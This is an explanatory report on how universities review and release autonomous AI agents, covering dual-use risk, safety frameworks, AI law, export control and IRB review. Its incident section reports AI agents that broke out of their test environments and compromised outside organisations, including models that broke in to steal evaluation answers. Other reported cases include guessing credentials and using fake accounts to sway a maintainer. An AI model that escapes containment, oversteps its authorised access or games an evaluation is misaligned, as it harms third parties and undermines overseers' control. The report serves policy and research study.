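# Releasing autonomous AI agents from university research: review, risk and openness

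## What a university releases when it releases an agent

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it can choose and carry out actions towards a goal. A chatbot returns text for its user to act on, whereas an agent can itself open web pages, run programs or operate laboratory equipment, then check the results and decide what to do next. University groups build agents to find out what they can do and how they fail. Some of these agents attack computer networks or plan laboratory work.

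University groups often publish their software as well as their findings. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) listed 67 agents available at the end of 2024. Of the 18 from academic groups, 16 had released code, compared with 17 of the 49 built by companies. The academic share probably overstates how open university work is, because the index mainly admitted systems that were on sale or open source and would have excluded prototypes that stayed in the laboratory. A newer edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), concentrates on 30 widely used products, so it has less information on university prototypes. Safety information was scarcer than code in the first index, where 13 of the 67 systems had a public safety policy and only six had public information about outside safety testing.

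### Model and harness

The harness is everything around the model that lets it act. It supplies the instructions, describes the tools, passes the model's choices to those tools and returns the results. Many authors call it a scaffold, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing "an agent" means testing the harness and model working together. Releasing an agent likewise means releasing the combination.

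MolmoWeb, a web-browsing agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the University of Washington and UNC-Chapel Hill, is a harmless example. A user might ask for the cheapest nonstop flights from Seattle to Tokyo. The harness sends the model that instruction, a screenshot of the browser and a record of recent actions. The model writes a short thought and names one action, such as clicking at a point, typing, scrolling or going to an address. The browser carries out the action, the harness takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (*MolmoWeb*, 2026) allowed up to 100 steps per task in their main tests.

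Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's ability comes from the harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On a set of 45 hard programming tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning with the same harness. Particular pairings were exceptions, with one harness trailing by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading by 14 with another. *Meta-Harness* (2026) argues instead that the harness often matters as much as the model, and cites a sixfold performance gap on a single benchmark.

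The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Liu and Han compare mature harnesses with one another, while *LongHarness Bench* (2026) compares models with and without a harness on long-context reasoning tasks. In the latter comparison, weaker models tended to gain most. Qwen3.8-27B, a small downloadable model, rose from 0% to 38.5% with its best harness, while the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol rose from 60% to 68%. Another harness may therefore add a great deal for someone with a weak model and no harness, but little for someone who already has a good one.

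### What each artefact lets another person do

Along with a study's findings, a university can release prompts, harness code, model weights, logs and test environments. These artefacts differ in how much work they save the person who downloads them.

The paper alone saves the least work for anyone trying to build a similar agent. Gupta and colleagues list the actions MolmoWeb can take, its mix of training data and its main training settings, including the use of 64 high-end processors. A well-funded team could build something similar from that description, but a casual reader could not.

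Prompts are easier to reuse because they are plain text and work in other people's harnesses. To produce training examples for MolmoWeb, the researchers also built a system in which one model sets a subgoal, another carries it out in the browser and a third checks the result. Anyone who has the instructions for those roles can quickly try them with different models. A group that publishes its prompts in an appendix may therefore have released much of a simple agent, even if its repository stays closed.

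With the harness code, another person can run the agent without building it. They can also add a tool, remove a step that requires human confirmation, or later connect a stronger model. Releasing the weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, gives others more control. They can run the model on their own hardware, where no provider can see their requests or close their account, and train it further for a new purpose. Ai2 published MolmoWeb's weights in two sizes, small enough for people to run the agent themselves.

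Logs record what an agent saw, wrote and did at each step. Other researchers can use them to study its behaviour without paying for new runs, and also to train other models. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had Gemini 3 Pro, a large proprietary model, attempt 3,000 browsing tasks and kept the 2,322 runs that an automated judge marked as successful. They then trained a small downloadable model on those logs. Its success rate on separate test tasks rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, level with an unmodified model three times its size. On a business platform that was not in the training data, it rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. Logs from a supervised model can therefore be used to give some of its skill to a model that nobody supervises.

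A test environment lets an agent act without touching anyone's real systems. Lù and Reddy used WebArena, a set of self-hosted sites that includes a forum, a shop and a map service. Outsiders can use such an environment to check a published result and to practise. The evaluation software for MolmoWeb also generates new training data, according to Ai2's *MolmoWeb* (2026).

Released artefacts do not always include the safeguards used in a public demonstration. Ai2's demonstration of MolmoWeb works only on approved websites, rejects unsafe requests and blocks actions on password and credit card fields. Ai2 states that these limits are part of the demonstration and not the model, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the agent without them. However, Ai2 also left logins and payments out of the training tasks.

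### Dual use, and how an agent differs from a hacking tool

Dual-use research is research meant to do good whose results could also be used to do serious harm. The term is most familiar from the life sciences, where an experiment that explains how a pathogen spreads might also help someone spread it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) acknowledges that this description fits a great deal of science. Suppressing all such research would hold back medicine and defensive work along with misuse, but it is difficult to identify the results that would be both easy to misuse and gravely harmful if misused.

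Computer security has faced this problem for decades. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and their tools work just as well without it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), an audit of 54 papers on offensive agents, calls such an agent "re-pointable" because whoever obtains it can aim it at a target that never consented. The same is true of older tools, but *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that agents are different in kind and describes three ways in which an agent is indeterminate.

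**Behaviour.** A conventional tool follows fixed rules and gives much the same output each time. A language model samples its next step from a range of possibilities, and the reasons it gives afterwards may not be the real ones. The randomness is often deliberate. MolmoWeb completed 68.5% of the tasks on one benchmark with random sampling and 61.4% when it always took the most likely step. Users can also replace an agent's model after release, so they may run a different tool from the one the group tested. Happe and colleagues note that existing penetration-testing agents improved sharply when stronger models arrived in late 2025.

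A conventional exploit targets one known weakness, so its developer can warn the affected vendor before publishing it. An agent has a general goal and a broad set of tools, so there may be no single vendor to warn. It can also pick up hostile instructions from a page it reads, or leave the environment its operators meant it to stay in. Happe and colleagues point to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments during security evaluations and compromised outside services.

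Skilled testers used to train for years, and they absorbed professional ethics along the way. An agent that plans and carries out an attack from a plain-language request requires far less skill to use, so its makers can no longer predict who will use it.

Happe and colleagues concede that each property has precedents. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks, have unpredictable findings, but they produce inert reports and mostly serve defenders with suitable infrastructure. Nessus, a scanner that looks for known weaknesses, can have unpredictable and even catastrophic effects on a power plant's delicate control systems, but few people can access those systems and testers work under agreed rules. Metasploit, a library of ready-made exploits, opened attack techniques to many more users, but its modules come from a curated set and the operator picks the target.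 In each case, the remaining limits can make up for the missing one. Happe and colleagues claim that agents loosen all three limits at once, which to their knowledge no earlier class of offensive tool has done.

The claim rests on a comparison of a few well-known tools, not a systematic survey, and it needs two qualifications. First, all three properties also describe MolmoWeb, which samples its actions, can work on almost any website and is open to anyone with suitable hardware. Indeterminacy is therefore a general feature of agents and cannot be used alone to identify the dangerous ones. The danger depends on an agent's tools and task. Second, an agent is only as widely available as the model it needs. If it works well only with a hosted model, the provider can screen customers and refuse requests, but users can avoid these controls if a capable open-weight model is available. Happe and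 colleagues cite recent work in which small local models achieved competitive results at some security tasks.

Their account also treats the three properties as independent, but in practice one change can affect all of them. A stronger model changes how the agent behaves, extends what it can reach and reduces the skill its user needs. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a deliberately small harness for security experiments. It defends the release with a common argument, that the harness's offensive capability comes from the underlying models and not from its code. This may well be right on the day of release, but it also means that the same code can become more capable later even if its developers do nothing further.

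### Who can stop or shape a release, and when

Several people and bodies have some say over what a university group publishes, but they act at different times and most see only part of the work.

| Who | When they can act | What they can do | Where their influence ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator (the academic who leads the project) | From first design to upload | Decide what to build, test, publish or withhold | Cannot recall copies after release |
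| Institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on human participants | Before the study starts | Ask for changes or refuse approval | Often has no role if no people take part |
| Other university offices, such as legal, export control and IT security | During the project | Advise on the law, restrict use of the network | Often depend on the group to consult them |
| Funder | Before the award and at reporting dates | Attach conditions on safety or openness | Judges a plan before anyone knows what the agent can do |
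| Model provider | Whenever the agent calls a hosted model | Refuse requests, monitor use, close accounts | Has no control over downloaded weights |
| Preprint server | At submission | Decline or delay the manuscript | Does not control code on other sites |
| Code host | After upload | Remove a repository that breaks its terms | Cannot remove copies elsewhere |
| Conference | After submission | Require an ethics statement, ask for changes, reject the paper | Cannot undo an earlier release |

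Happe and Cito observe in their audit that a study that runs an offensive agent against an isolated laboratory network, with no human participants, typically does not trigger ethics review. Yet outsiders expect the IRB, more often than any other body, to catch a dangerous release. Isolating the network makes the experiment safe and keeps it outside the IRB's review, but does not affect what strangers do with the code.

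Conferences have more explicit powers. Six major security conferences reserve the right to reject 2026 submissions that handle ethics badly. Conferences do not necessarily require authors to publish everything, though. The checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, encourages authors to release code, but reviewers should not reject a paper merely for lacking it unless the code is central to the contribution. *WEBSERV* (2025) reproduces the wording.

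Conference review usually comes after the code and the preprint are public, and some papers never go to a conference. Of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit, 19 came from a search for preprints missing from the main index of published research. The Cochise preprint appeared in May 2026, and the conference that accepted the paper met in October. Ai2 released MolmoWeb's weights, data and evaluation tools on 24 March 2026 and the full code on 10 April, when it also announced that the technical report was on a preprint server. If a reviewer objects after such a release, the authors can still revise the paper, but other people may already have the agent.

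Until the upload, the decision rests largely with the principal investigator. The safety frameworks of the large AI companies bind only those companies. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) raises the possibility that funders and institutions could follow the model of biosafety and require evaluations before deployment, limits on capabilities and audit logs for agents with biological, chemical or cyber tools. The life sciences already have formal oversight of dual-use research, though the United States replaced its rules in July 2026. It is still unclear whether the existing checks on agents are enough if people use those checks early and well, or whether universities need a similar review before they release an agent.

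## Finding out which rules apply outside the frontier companies

Most rules for advanced AI apply to whoever trains or sells a model. A university group that builds a harness around another organisation's model usually does neither, so many of these rules do not apply to it. The group still needs to check them, because an upload, a change of model or a test that involves a live network can change which rules apply.

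### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking the dangerous capabilities of its most advanced models to safeguards and release decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

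A typical framework starts from a threat, such as a model that helps someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that threat would become severe. It then tests its models, usually before release and at intervals during training. When a model approaches the threshold, the company has to protect the weights more tightly and add safeguards against misuse, and it may have to delay the release. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company does not deploy a model rated "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" rating requires safeguards even during development.

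All twelve frameworks include safeguards for deployed models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Ten cover the threat of cyberattacks.

Some thresholds describe agents, such as one of OpenAI's for a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. But the commitment concerns OpenAI's own models. A university group that connects the same model to the same equipment has made no such commitment, and no framework requires it to test the combination. Seven of the twelve companies intend to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which should narrow the gap, but they cannot test the model with harnesses that don't exist yet.

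The US government's review of frontier models has a similar limit. An executive order of June 2026 required agencies to design a voluntary process for reviewing models that pose serious cyber risks. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, reports that the process excludes open-source models and encourages companies to share their proprietary models shortly before release. It has no step at which a university could submit a harness, and the benchmarks used to decide which models qualify are classified.

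### Thresholds in California and New York

California and New York have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into law. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers". The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the term covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

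MolmoWeb, a web-browsing agent trained on 64 high-end processors, is far below the compute threshold. At 10^15 operations a second each, a round figure for such chips, those processors would need about 50 years of continuous work to reach 10^26 operations. A group that only writes a harness does no training.

New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended in March 2026, uses the same two thresholds and requires large developers to publish the same kind of framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement begins in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. California has no such exemption, so SB 53 applies to any university there that trains a large enough model.

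A developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a short transparency report on release and report critical incidents if its model is above the compute threshold. This could matter to a group that adapts someone else's model. New York adds the computing power of later modifications to that of the original training run, so further training of a very large open-weight model could produce a frontier model even if the group's own share of the computing was tiny. An accredited university in New York could rely on the academic exemption, but a start-up that took over the project would have to check again whether the rules apply. In California, the group should ask the university's lawyers whether it becomes a frontier developer by further training such a model.

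Neither law bases its thresholds on what an agent can do. A harness for attacking networks falls outside them, just as one for booking flights does, if its developers have not trained a frontier model.

### The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is harder to rule out because it covers AI systems as well as general-purpose models, and it applies to providers in any country who place either on the EU market. Two exclusions apply to research, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* gives their wording after the 2026 amendments.

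Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the work must still comply with other EU law. According to Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory introduction (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

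The sole-purpose condition in Article 2(6) is strict. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the article exempts only some of the systems an organisation uses internally. If a university's IT office began using a research group's network-testing agent for routine security checks, the agent would have a second purpose. A partnership with a company can raise the same problem if the company hopes to develop a product.

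Neither Article 2(6) nor Article 2(8) of the AI Act mentions posting code on a public site. Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that doing so can end the exemption. On their reading, Article 2(6) exempts a system that researchers use themselves or give directly to a collaborator, but not one that they place on the market. Article 2(8) explicitly stops applying once a system is placed on the market. The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so a free download could count.

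Wernick and Meding consider whether an upload might instead be part of the research. Conferences encourage authors to publish their code, and other researchers build on it. On a narrow definition, however, research is only the investigation, which a group can finish without uploading anything.

A university laboratory could object that giving away code is not a commercial activity. Under the EU's guidance on product law, that is decided case by case, based on factors such as how regularly someone supplies goods and with what intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not normally count as commercial. Wernick and Meding reply that nonprofit organisations can still act commercially, that the Act covers professional activity, and that its definition of a provider includes public bodies. A university can therefore be a provider, but their argument does not establish that every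 upload makes it one. A repository that accompanies a single paper is more plausibly non-commercial than a product that the group maintains for a corporate sponsor.

A group that releases a general-purpose model is in a less secure legal position. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the European Commission's guidelines list uploading such a model to a public catalogue, hub or repository as an example of placing it on the market. The legal definition still requires a commercial activity, so the example does not settle whether an academic release counts. But a group cannot safely assume that a research label on the download page is enough to exempt the model.

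A system that loses the research exclusion does not automatically face heavy duties. The Act's main obligations concern prohibited practices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, with separate transparency rules for certain other systems. High-risk uses include some in education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to those transparency rules. This exclusion may be more useful for a harness than either of the research exclusions. A general tool for testing laboratory networks is not obviously high-risk, but the same tool offered for protecting a power grid would need closer assessment.

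Harness code published without a model might not be an AI system under the Act, which defines one as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. In an agent, the model does the inferring. The argument is weaker for a package that includes a model, or for a public demonstration that anyone can use, because combining a model with components such as a user interface creates a system, as Wernick and Meding note.

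Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models instead of complete systems where possible, to state that the release is solely for research and not for high-risk uses, and to make downloaders agree to those limits. Publishing only the model suits agent research poorly, because studies are often about the combination of model and harness. Wernick and Meding also acknowledge that such disclaimers do not work well for general-purpose models and would not hold where a release poses obvious risks to health or safety. Fines can reach €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules and €35 million for prohibited practices. The penalties mainly target companies, but public bodies such as universities can face them too.

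Researchers have asked for more detail on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a Commission notice from January. Those examples are quite different from the ordinary practice of posting an agent's code with a preprint.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and the dispute over testing

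On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its internal network. The agent had entered through the system that handles users' dataset uploads and spread across temporary cloud environments before the company contained it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own and had been undergoing a cybersecurity test. Coleman reports that the agent had used a previously unknown security flaw to leave its test environment and reach the internet. The Next Web reports that two OpenAI models took part and that they broke in to steal the hidden answers to their evaluation.

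Anthropic later disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies after guessing credentials it treated as within the scope of its test.

Outside testers have had the same problem. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The agent tried to insert a malicious change into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to win over one of its maintainers. A university that tests the same kind of model could face a similar incident even if it hasn't trained a model itself.

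The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers objected that testing falls under the AI Act's research exemption.

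The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software package distribution service. This suggests that the Commission already considers some testing incidents to be covered by the Act.

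Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can act on a model before its release. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a product enters the market or goes into service. An unreleased model may not have reached either point, even if it has already broken into someone's computers.

The dispute remained open on 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

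Universities may learn less from the outcome than they would like. The Commission's lifecycle argument concerns duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it would not automatically apply to someone who writes a harness. The limit on real-world testing in Article 2(8) is closer to a university's situation. Wernick and Meding explain that real-world testing means trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and they connect the resulting duties with high-risk systems. A planned trial on a live hospital network could fit that description, but an accidental escape fits it less well because the researchers intended to keep the system inside the laboratory.

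Even if a research exclusion from the AI Act applies, the group and the university are still subject to other laws, including those against unauthorised access to computers. Isolating the test network therefore matters legally as well as technically.

### Export control of intrusion software

Export law can restrict software because of what it does, so it is more relevant to an offensive agent than a threshold based on training. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. A 2013 amendment added intrusion software, broadly meaning software for breaking into computers. The EU also controls it under its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation.

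Security researchers objected that the controls would obstruct defensive work. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may need to send technical details, and sometimes working code, abroad. International bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, depend on such exchanges. Happe and colleagues recount how researchers, bug-bounty platforms and major vendors opposed the controls between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to implement the amendment as originally written, and governments later narrowed it to allow for benign security work.

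The narrowing helps a researcher who reports a flaw to the people able to fix it, but not necessarily a group that releases an agent able to look for and exploit many different flaws. Happe and colleagues still criticise both the amendment and the EU regulation for hindering routine research, which suggests that the exception for benign work leaves some uncertainty.

A university's export-control office should look at the artefacts and at who will receive them. Publishing code for everyone and sending a private copy to a foreign colleague may fall under different rules, and those rules vary by country. The check has to come before the first transfer, which may happen months before the public release if a group shares its working repository with a partner abroad.

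Export controls can also take away the model an agent depends on. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce placed controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Coleman, Anthropic effectively had to disable both models for customers worldwide. Amazon had reportedly shown officials how a user could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July after agreeing to strengthen its filters. During those weeks, an academic agent built on either model would have stopped working, even if its own code was not subject to export controls.

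### Provider terms and vetted access

Company rules apply indirectly to academics who use hosted models, because they must accept the provider's terms of use to open an account. The provider's monitoring and refusals are among the safeguards that companies promise in their frontier safety frameworks, so these frameworks may affect a university even though they do not bind it.

Tighter safeguards can obstruct legitimate research. When Fable 5 returned in July, its stronger filters aggressively blocked output that might provide dangerous cyber capabilities. Filters cannot always distinguish an isolated university laboratory from an intruder, so a network-testing agent may stop halfway through an authorised experiment. The network owner's permission does not replace the model provider's, so the group should read the provider's terms before it designs the study and ask about any test that the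 filters are likely to interrupt.

Vetted access programmes exempt selected users from general restrictions by giving them a more capable or less restricted model. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity coalition it had launched in April. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, then released them publicly on 9 July. Such programmes allow useful work to continue under supervision, but they also let companies and governments decide which researchers can study the strongest models. A European university outside Project Glasswing would have had no access to Mythos 5 that July, even if it had planned its research carefully.

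This channel doesn't exist with an open-weight model, because the agent's requests never reach the maker. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall such models after release. Users can bypass the safeguards or remove them through further training, often at little cost. Researchers can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it, and standard tests may not reveal the change.

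A licence may still forbid certain uses, but someone has to discover breaches and enforce the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence explicitly prohibited it. Providers of hosted models have records to examine, and Happe and colleagues drew on abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google periodically publish. Nobody can compile an equivalent record of what people do with downloaded weights.

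Later users can swap the model, so testing the harness with a well-guarded commercial model does not show that the released harness will be equally well guarded.

### A worked check

Suppose a group at a Californian university, with a partner in Germany, builds an agent that searches an isolated laboratory network for weaknesses. The group writes the harness but doesn't train a model, and it plans to publish the code under an open-source licence. The agent first runs on a hosted commercial model and later on an open-weight one.

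| Check | Hosted commercial model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Binds the provider, whose safeguards may limit the agent | May have governed the maker's decision to release the weights, but does not govern the group's use |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Do not apply to a group that has trained no frontier model | Same answer, unless the group further trains a very large model |
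| AI Act during the tests | Article 2(8) should cover work on the isolated network | Same answer |
| AI Act after the code is public | The open-source exclusion probably covers a general research tool | Same answer for the code, but a separate question for any weights the group uploads |
| Export control | Needs an answer before the German partner receives the code | Needs a further answer if the group sends modified weights |
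| Provider terms | Apply to every run | Only the model's licence remains |

The group should first ask the hosted model's provider whether its terms allow the experiment, and keep the reply in case a reviewer or university officer later wants to see it. It should tell the export-control office about the shared repository as well as the planned publication. For the AI Act, the group should record that it built the agent for research, keep the tests on the isolated network and avoid advertising the tool for a high-risk use.

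Switching to an open-weight model doesn't change most of the legal answers. But it removes the provider's filters and monitoring, so the group must itself restrict what the agent can reach and record each run. Isolation also matters more, because no provider can cut the agent off if it escapes its environment.

Suppose the group then improves the open-weight model by training it on logs from successful tests, and wants to publish the new version. For California, it has to check whether the base model was large enough that the group might count as a frontier developer. In Europe, the new version may count as a general-purpose model, and the Commission's guidelines treat uploading such a model to a public repository as a way of placing it on the market. If the logs came from the earlier runs on the commercial model, the group must also check whether that provider's terms allow it to train another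 model on them.

A trial on the university's working network would again raise the question of whether the AI Act applies, because the agent would have left the laboratory. The trial could also involve staff and student data, in which case the institutional review board may have a role.

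## Taking the study to an institutional review board

An institutional review board (IRB) protects the people involved in a study. Its role in an agent project depends on what the researchers do to those people and what information they collect about them. A few interviews about a harmless agent may need the board's approval, while building a powerful offensive agent may involve no one for the board to protect.

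### How a US board decides whether it has a case

US boards work under the Common Rule, a policy shared by many federal agencies. The current wording is in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The policy covers research on human subjects that a participating agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Universities generally require approval for other human-subjects research too, according to *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025).

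"Research" means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", including development, testing and evaluation. Most university work on agents easily meets that definition.

A "human subject" is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information. The researcher may interact with the person, or change the person's surroundings for the study, and analyse what happens, or may obtain, use or generate private information that can readily be linked to the person. Communication counts as interaction, but the information must still be about the person. A researcher who has an agent send fake invoices to employees, to see who pays, is learning about people, whereas one who emails a company about a flaw in its product is learning about software.

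Some human-subjects research is exempt from most of the Common Rule. Surveys and interviews qualify if, for example, the researchers record the answers in a way that does not readily identify anyone. Brief, harmless tasks can also qualify if adults agree to them in advance. If the researchers deceive people about the purpose of such a task, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed to take part after being told that they might be misled.

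A study can receive expedited review if it is of a listed type and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more risk than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. The board's chair or an experienced member can then approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. A full board has at least five members, including one from outside the university and one whose main concerns are not scientific.

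A board may also waive informed consent, but only if it finds that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare, and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Applied to agents, these rules would probably lead to the following results.

| Study | Human subjects? | Likely route |
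|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks virtual machines that the group owns | No | No IRB review |
| An agent tests a company's server with permission | Usually not | No IRB review, unless the group collects private data about people |
| Volunteers attempt a task with and without an agent | Yes | Exempt if the task is brief and harmless and the other conditions are met, otherwise expedited or full review |
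| An agent searches a working network that holds staff email | Yes, if the group obtains identifiable private information | Expedited or full review |
| An agent sends deceptive messages to employees | Yes | Probably full review, with a request to waive consent |

Researchers should ask for a determination before the experiment, even if they expect the board to decide that no review is needed. The board can then correct a mistake while they can still change the design.

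### Why laboratory tests and later misuse fall outside

An agent that attacks the researchers' own machines produces information about software. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers and judged that ethics review did not apply to 44 of them. Of the other ten, nine could have benefited from a review but reported none, and one described an ethical screening that found no need for a board.

Even when a board has a study to review, the Common Rule limits what it may consider. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the board compares the risks to subjects with the benefits to them and the importance of the expected knowledge. It should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" (the regulation's example is effects on public policy) among the risks within its responsibility.

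The rule treats the benefits and risks of dual-use research unequally. A board can count the value of knowing how agents break into networks as a benefit of a study, but should not count the possibility that someone will later use that knowledge to break into a network.

A narrow reading of the exclusion would not be enough to bring the release within the board's remit, because the same provision concerns risks to subjects, and a stranger whose server is attacked with the released code was never a subject of the study. A board member could reasonably argue for such a reading on the grounds that an attack in the week after an upload is hardly "long-range", or that a working program is more than "knowledge".

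Boards have more room to consider bystanders during the research. They must have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others". *The protection of non subjects from research harm*, from an HHS advisory committee, notes that the regulations otherwise contain little about non-subjects but that boards commonly consider them. A board reviewing a study with volunteers could therefore ask what would happen if the agent left the test network.

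The board can also affect the release of some artefacts, because it has to check that a study adequately protects participants' privacy and the confidentiality of their data. If an agent's logs contain volunteers' messages or files, the board can require the group to remove identifying details or keep the logs private. It has no similar reason to restrict the harness code, although the code may be much more useful to an attacker than the logs.

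### The Linux kernel study

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing infrastructure. The kernel's developers review proposed changes, called patches, before accepting them. The researchers sent them several "hypocrite commits", small patches that appear to fix a minor fault but also introduce a hidden one. They did not tell the developers about the experiment.

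The study did not use an AI agent, but it raised a question that also applies to agents whose messages or code reach people outside the laboratory. The researchers explained in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the patches.

The patches came from two anonymous email accounts. The programme committee of the conference that had accepted the paper, IEEE S&P (2021), reported that three patches contained flaws and the developers accepted none of them, that a fourth turned out to be valid, and that a fifth, unrelated to the study, was sent by accident. The committee added that the developers may have rejected the flawed patches without noticing the flaws, and that the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

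Four reviewers had rated the paper highly. One briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but the committee did not follow it up. After the authors posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, other researchers objected that the study had experimented on people. The conference chairs then asked the authors to consult their IRB. The IRB decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

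Whether the study counted as human subjects research depends on what the researchers were studying. They interacted with maintainers and recorded the responses, which suggests that it did. But if the information was about a review process rather than the people who carried it out, the study could fall outside the definition. The conference's committee remained divided on this point. It also found that the researchers had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment, so the board based its answer on an incomplete description.

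The dispute grew in April 2021, when members of the same group sent five more patches from a different project, which the university later described as poor in quality but submitted in good faith. On 21 April, the kernel's maintainers banned the whole university from contributing, and the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) announced that the department had suspended the research. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board arranged a new review of 435 contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The developers spent far more time dealing with the study's consequences than reviewing the few patches it set out to test.

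Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April. In their letter, they explained that they had experimented on the kernel community without its knowledge or permission, and that they did not want the paper to become a model for other researchers. They wrote that a better approach would be to ask a project's leaders to approve the goals and methods beforehand. The leaders could then agree to a test without warning every reviewer.

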